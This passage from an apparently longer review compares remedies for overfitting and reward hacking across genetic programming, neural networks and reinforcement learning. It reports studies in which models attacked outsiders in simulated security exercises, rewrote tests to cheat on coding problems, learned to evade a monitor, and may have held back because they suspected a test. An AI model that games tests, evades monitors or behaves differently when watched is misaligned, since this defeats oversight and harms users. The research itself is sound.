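A narrow learner can generalise as intended without understanding anything or caring about the user. For example, an evolved program with a correct sorting routine can sort lists it did not encounter during evolution. However, it is reliable only within that task. If a user asks for a sorted list of patients and wants the most urgent cases at the top, the program cannot infer that preference.

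A general learner can handle such cases only if it works out what people intend and acts on that knowledge. Greater ability helps it work out what they intend, but the tests of o3 and Mythos 5 are good evidence that ability doesn't guarantee it will act accordingly. Both models could describe the problem with an action that they took or planned anyway.

Behaviour alone is a weak test of that influence. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises in which a model could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But GPT-5.5's written reasoning for not attacking was mostly about practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's was mostly about an attack being harmful or out of scope. Without those obstacles, the two models might behave differently.

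Even Opus 5.5's result is ambiguous, because the newer Anthropic models suspected they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, and models that suspect this generally don't attack. They may have held back out of concern for the outsider or because they recognised the test. Finding out which would require exercises that the models can't distinguish from real work.

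## Whether the same remedies work for every method

If two learning methods fail for the same reason, a remedy for one should also work for the other. Many remedies in genetic programming have close counterparts in gradient-based learning, sometimes because researchers in one field copied them from the other. Most of these remedies narrow only one or two of the three gaps.

### Held-out cases and early stopping

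A learner often picks up the real pattern before it starts fitting noise, and early stopping takes advantage of this. The designer sets some cases aside as a validation set, tracks the error on them during training, and keeps the version with the lowest error.

A lasting rise in validation error is hard to tell from a temporary one. In the 1990s, Lutz Prechelt compared several rules for deciding when to stop training neural networks. One rule divides the rise in validation error above its lowest value so far, in percent, by recent progress in training, in thousandths. Suppose validation error has risen 5%. If the training error over the last few rounds averaged 2%, or 20 thousandths, above the lowest in those rounds, training is still making progress, and the result is 5/20, or 0.25. If it averaged only 0.1% above, progress has almost stopped, and the result is 5. Training ends when the result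 passes a threshold. Prechelt found that slower rules improved generalisation by about 4% on average but took about four times as long.

In *Where Should We Stop?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues used this rule in genetic programming on 15 regression problems. With a threshold of 51, runs took between 24% and 87% of the usual time. The error on new data was significantly lower on two problems and significantly higher on none. Prechelt had used thresholds of up to 7.5, but in genetic programming a threshold of 7 made the evolved formulas significantly worse on four problems. The rule worked for both methods but needed a higher threshold in genetic programming.

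Gonçalves, Silva and colleagues (2017), in *Unsure When to Stop?*, made a closer comparison by building both programs and networks through random mutation. One of their stopping rules needs no validation set. It measures what share of the mutations that reduce the training error also make the errors more even across cases. For networks on two of the three drug datasets, that share fell from over 90% to under 20% between iterations 50 and 100. After that, most improvements came from fitting some cases much better than others. Using such signs to decide when to stop gave competitive results for both programs and networks. This is good evidence that the remedy doesn't depend on what the method builds, but neither version used gradients.

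*Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook, warns that the validation error of large networks trained by gradient descent may rise and fall several times, so early stopping is useful mostly on small datasets. Early stopping could have ended training on the division task tens of thousands of steps before the network learned to divide.

Frequent checks against a validation set can also cause overfitting to that set, especially if it is small, according to *GeNeX* (2026). Gagné, Schoenauer and colleagues saw signs of this in evolved programs that classified radar signals (*Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure*). The programs they chose by validation error averaged 7.5% error on the validation set but 11.3% on the test set.

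Early stopping mainly narrows the sampling gap, but it can also narrow the deployment gap if the held-out cases resemble those met in use. *Early Stopping Criteria to Counteract Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, by Tuite, Agapitos and colleagues, used validation and test inputs that covered twice the range of the training inputs. The most patient stopping rules found the generation with the lowest validation error in all 30 runs on each problem. That generation also had the lowest test error in 28 runs on one problem, but in only 17 on the other.

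Testing on held-out cases doesn't reveal a faulty scorer if the same scorer marks them. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained language models by reinforcement learning to answer medical questions, with a cheap language model judging each answer against a list of criteria. On a separate benchmark, the cheap judge's score kept rising and reached 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. A stopping rule based on the cheap judge would have let training continue. The stronger judge's scores would have shown the decline, but that judge cost 20 times as much to run.

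### Penalties on size and distance

Parsimony pressure is a penalty on program size. Like weight decay and KL penalties, it subtracts something from the score:

$$\text{score} - c\cdot(\text{number of nodes}), \qquad \text{score} - c\sum_i \theta_i^2, \qquad \text{score} - \beta\cdot\text{KL}.$$

De França (2025) reports in *Alleviating Overfitting in Transformation-Interaction-Rational Symbolic Regression with Multi-Objective Optimization* that the result can depend heavily on the penalty's weight, $c$, and that the best value differs between datasets. On small datasets, the method's formulas sometimes fitted the training data perfectly but predicted new cases worse than a constant equal to the average of those cases. Penalizing size helped, and treating size as a second objective removed the need to choose $c$, but on small datasets the further gain was small and not statistically significant.

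Gagné and colleagues favored smaller programs only when accuracy was tied, and picked the final program with a validation set. On breast cancer data, this reduced the average program size from 83.4 nodes to 6.5, while the test error went from 3.4% to 3.3%. None of their techniques clearly lowered the test error across six datasets. Parsimony pressure therefore greatly reduces bloat but does not reliably reduce the sampling gap, which fits the earlier evidence that the two problems are largely separate.

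Weight decay had a larger effect in the division experiment, where the median network generalised about 13 times as fast with it. One likely reason is that smaller parameters limit how sharply a network's output can change, whereas a short formula's output can still change sharply. Researchers in genetic programming have also tried remedies other than limiting formula size. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Regression* (2024) adapts a neural network technique that favours solutions whose loss stays low under small disturbances.

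A KL penalty works differently because it favours whatever the starting model already does. If training finds the best trade-off between reward and divergence, the odds of an exploit $E$ against an honest answer $H$ become

$$\frac{\pi(E)}{\pi(H)} = \frac{\pi_0(E)}{\pi_0(H)}\; e^{(r_E-r_H)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the starting model's probabilities and $r$ the rewards. Suppose a language model starts out writing a real sort 500 times as often as it returns an empty list, and the empty list earns one point more. With $\beta = 0.25$, the real sort is still about nine times as common after training. With $\beta = 0.1$, the empty list is 44 times as common.

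The same formula shows why it is a poor idea to keep the search close to a random population of programs. In the earlier example, a program that reverses its input was drawn at random 64 million times as often as a real sort. Suppose the designer adds shuffled lists, so that a real sort earns one point more than reversal. With $\beta = 0.25$, reversal would still be over a million times as common as a real sort, because the penalty would preserve the bias of the random programs. A KL penalty can help with any of the three gaps, but only if the starting model already does better on that gap than a model trained on the score alone would.

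GenProg starts from a program that mostly works, so a preference for small patches, which stay close to that program, would be the natural counterpart of a KL penalty. But deleting a feature is often a small edit, and trimming unnecessary edits from GenProg's patches did not reduce overfitting.

Evidence on KL penalties in language models is mixed. A large enough penalty stopped the nonsense answers in the experiment that rewarded short responses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on scores from a language-model judge, once without a KL penalty and four times with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. All five versions hacked the reward in similar ways. A stronger penalty might have worked, but it would also have limited real improvement. When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, even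 a small divergence can allow a very large increase in measured reward without real improvement.

### New cases every generation

Gonçalves and Silva (2013), in *Balancing Learning and Overfitting in Genetic Programming with Interleaved Sampling*, tested an unusually severe remedy, which scores each generation of programs on a single randomly chosen training case. In their toxicity data, where each case is a molecule, a program that fits one molecule by luck benefits only when that molecule is chosen. With 117 training molecules and 200 generations, that happens less than twice per run on average. With the full training set, the lucky fit counts in every generation.

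This reduced overfitting on all three of their drug datasets but significantly improved predictions on new molecules in only two. On the third, which covers how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream, the programs also learned the training data slowly. Alternating between one case and all cases improved predictions on all three datasets, and it produced smaller programs without a size penalty. Using a single case only occasionally was no better than ordinary genetic programming. The earlier *Experiments on Controlling Overfitting in Genetic Programming* (Goncalves and Silva, 2011) used a toy problem on which a perfect fit to the training data always generalised badly. Changing the cases as much as possible between generations significantly reduced overfitting on that problem too.

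Gradient training of networks already does something similar, since each update normally uses a small random batch of the training data. That doesn't prevent memorising, because the same cases keep coming back and the parameters can store what was learned from each. The networks that memorised random labels were also trained on random batches. Training on data that never repeats is a stronger remedy, because the network can't reuse stored answers.

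Yang and colleagues applied the idea to the scoring criteria. Their method, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step and scores all answers to the same prompt on the rest. Over many steps, this scales every answer's average lead over its rivals by the same factor, but a lead on one criterion varies more than an equal lead spread over several. Suppose one answer leads by four points on a single criterion, while another leads by one point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average two points, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second only 1. Training may therefore reinforce a broad improvement more steadily than a trick that satisfies one criterion, though Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

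On science questions, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In the medical runs, dropping 60% gave slightly worse results than dropping none. Some criteria are also near-duplicates, and dropping each of three near-duplicates with a 50% chance removes all three only one time in eight. Dropping them as a group worked better, but the same lenient judge still scored the remaining criteria.

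New cases can't correct a faulty scorer, because the fault affects them too, as in the empty list example. Language models can also carry exploits over to new cases. Wu and Tang tested their two models on coding problems they had not trained on, again letting them rewrite the tests. One model cheated on 99.9% of the problems and the other on 78.9%.

New cases of the same kind therefore narrow the sampling gap. Varying the kind of case as well can narrow the deployment gap, as randomly placed coins did in CoinRun. AlphaEvolve improved when it was shown fewer earlier solutions, but this is a separate effect because the test cases stayed the same.

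### Selecting on one case at a time

Selecting programs by total score can pass over one that does something rare and useful. Suppose nine of ten training lists are in descending order and one is shuffled. A program that reverses its input gets nine right. Another program sorts only the shuffled list correctly, so it would lose any tournament against the first, even though it may contain part of a working sorting algorithm.

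Lexicase selection gives such programs a chance to become parents. To choose a parent, it puts the test cases in random order and keeps only the programs that do best on the first case. Of those, it keeps the ones that do best on the second, and so on until only one program is left or the cases run out. In this example, the shuffled list is the first case one time in ten, and the second program then becomes the parent. In a 2015 benchmark by Thomas Helmuth and Lee Spector, lexicase selection solved a task about replacing spaces with line breaks in 51 of 100 runs, compared with 8 for tournament selection.

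Lexicase selection is one of the clearer cases of a remedy from genetic programming that also works with gradient descent. *Particularity* (2023) describes gradient lexicase selection, which makes several copies of a neural network and trains each by gradient descent on a different part of the data. Lexicase selection then picks the copy that starts the next round. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Gradient Lexicase Selection* (2023) reports that the method improved generalisation in several popular image-classification networks but needed more computation. The method may not help network designs that researchers have already optimised extensively.

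Lexicase selection can narrow the sampling gap, and also the deployment gap if the training cases include a few of the kind that matter in use. It doesn't affect the specification gap, because a program that returns an empty list passes every case and so survives whatever order the cases are applied in.

### Using several scorers

The usual counterpart in reinforcement learning is an ensemble of reward models, which varies the scorer instead of the test cases. One cautious version gives each answer the lowest score it receives from any model in the ensemble. If each of five models independently has a 10% chance of overrating a certain bad answer, the chance that all five overrate it is 1 in 100,000.

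In 2024 Thomas Coste and colleagues reported that cautious ensembles almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling and improved performance by up to 70%. In policy-gradient training, an ensemble reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, because models trained on the same data tend to share errors. If all five models in an ensemble score long answers higher, the lowest of their scores will also be higher for long answers.

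Ensembles therefore narrow the specification gap and lexicase selection doesn't, so success with one is no evidence that the other would work on the same failure. Genetic programming could also use several scorers. If one scorer checked the order and another checked that every number was still there, taking the lower score would give the empty list zero.

### Tests and penalties that change during training

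In 1990 Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that each compare two numbers and swap them if they are in the wrong order. The aim was to sort 16 numbers in as few steps as possible. With ordinary test lists, the best network took 65 steps. When Hillis evolved the lists too, scoring a list higher when networks failed to sort it, the best network took 61. The best known solution at the time took 60.

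Tests that evolve alongside the programs narrow the sampling gap because they keep supplying cases that the current programs get wrong. They can also narrow the deployment gap if they can evolve into any kind of list that matters in use. A close counterpart in reinforcement learning is the method that concentrates training on the levels where a CoinRun agent falls furthest short.

However, such tests change the inputs but not the rule for judging the outputs. Hillis's method couldn't produce an empty list, because comparing and swapping can't remove a number. Andrea Arcuri and Xin Yao later evolved software repairs together with tests for them, and used a formal specification to decide whether each output was right. If that specification had required only that the numbers be in order, an empty list would have passed any test that could evolve.

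Narrowing the specification gap requires changing the scoring itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) presents Dynalize, which does this during reinforcement learning. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their reward-model scores and looks for undesirable habits that the scores seem to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time to a list. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list and subtracts half a point for each habit it finds. Dynalize removes penalties once responses stop triggering them.

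Baldo and colleagues trained a model for 200 steps on counselling and on creative writing, and judged it with separate benchmarks:

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The versions trained without Dynalize scored higher on the reward model alone but worse on the benchmarks. Without the penalties, about 60% of counselling replies to new prompts began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Dynalize reduced such habits but did not remove them all, and the benchmark scores of the versions trained with it also fell slightly after their peak. It can act only on habits that have already appeared and that the language model identifies as undesirable.

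Correcting the reward model once was not enough. Baldo and colleagues retrained it on the original 30,000 comparisons plus about 15,000 new ones that favoured good responses without the habits. Its accuracy on the test set hardly changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they used it to train a new model without penalties, the benchmark score again rose and then fell. The habits that Dynalize found with the new reward model were mostly different from the earlier ones. This resembles SocioHack, where patches closed individual loopholes but the search kept finding others.

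Dynalize does not require gradients, so a language model could also review the best programs in each generation of genetic programming and add penalties to their scores. It would probably detect a program that returns an empty list quickly, but a subtle fault in a bloated program would be harder to find.

### When a penalty is too weak

A penalty applied to every instance of an exploit can still be too small to stop it. Suppose cheating always passes the tests, honest attempts pass one time in five, and a pass scores one point. Honest attempts then average 0.2 points. With a penalty of 0.5 points, cheating still scores 0.5, so training or selection continues to favour it, though more slowly. The penalty has to exceed 0.8 points before honest attempts score higher on average.

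*HACKTRACE* (2026) found this pattern in reinforcement learning on coding problems, where a monitor estimated how likely each attempt was to be cheating. Only strong penalties suppressed cheating. In longer training with a penalty of up to one point, cheating fell to zero with this monitor but stayed at 50.9% with one based on the model's own reports. A model also learned to evade a monitor that looked only at the wording of its code, which shows that a learner can exploit a monitor just as it can exploit other scorers.

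Wu and Tang discounted the reward for attempts with strong internal signs of shortcut-taking, which reduced cheating on new problems from 99.9% to 24.9% in one model and from 78.9% to 15.1% in the other. Both models also solved more problems without cheating. In SocioHack, by contrast, heavier penalties mostly just delayed the first loophole. The penalties were part of the simulated rules, so they did not affect plans that avoided triggering them.

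Evolved programs have no direct counterpart to penalties that depend on a network's internal activity, or to inoculation prompting, which doesn't stop the exploit itself. Remedies that change only the cases or the score can in principle work with any of the methods, including evolution strategies and best-of-n, but few experiments have tried them on more than one method.

An empty cell in the table means that none of the experiments described here tested that combination.

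| Remedy | Gap it can narrow | Genetic programming | Supervised networks | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out cases | Sampling; deployment if the cases resemble those in use | Shorter runs, similar error | Helps mostly on small datasets | Misses faults in a shared scorer |
| Penalty on size or parameters | Sampling | Much smaller programs, similar error | Faster generalisation on division | |
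| KL penalty | Any, if the starting model does well there | No trained model to stay close to | | Mixed results |
| Resampled cases | Sampling; deployment if the kind of case varies | Better predictions on new cases | Standard, but networks can still memorise | Moving the coin reduced wrong goals |
| Resampled criteria | Specification, in part | | | Smaller decline |
| Lexicase selection | Sampling; deployment if training includes the rare cases | More runs solved a benchmark task | Better image classification in several networks | |
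| Several scorers | Specification | | | Less hacking, but shared errors remain |
| Tests that evolve or adapt | Sampling and deployment | Shorter sorting networks | | Resists wrong goals if the levels vary enough |
| Penalties revised during training | Specification | | | Better results, but some habits remain |
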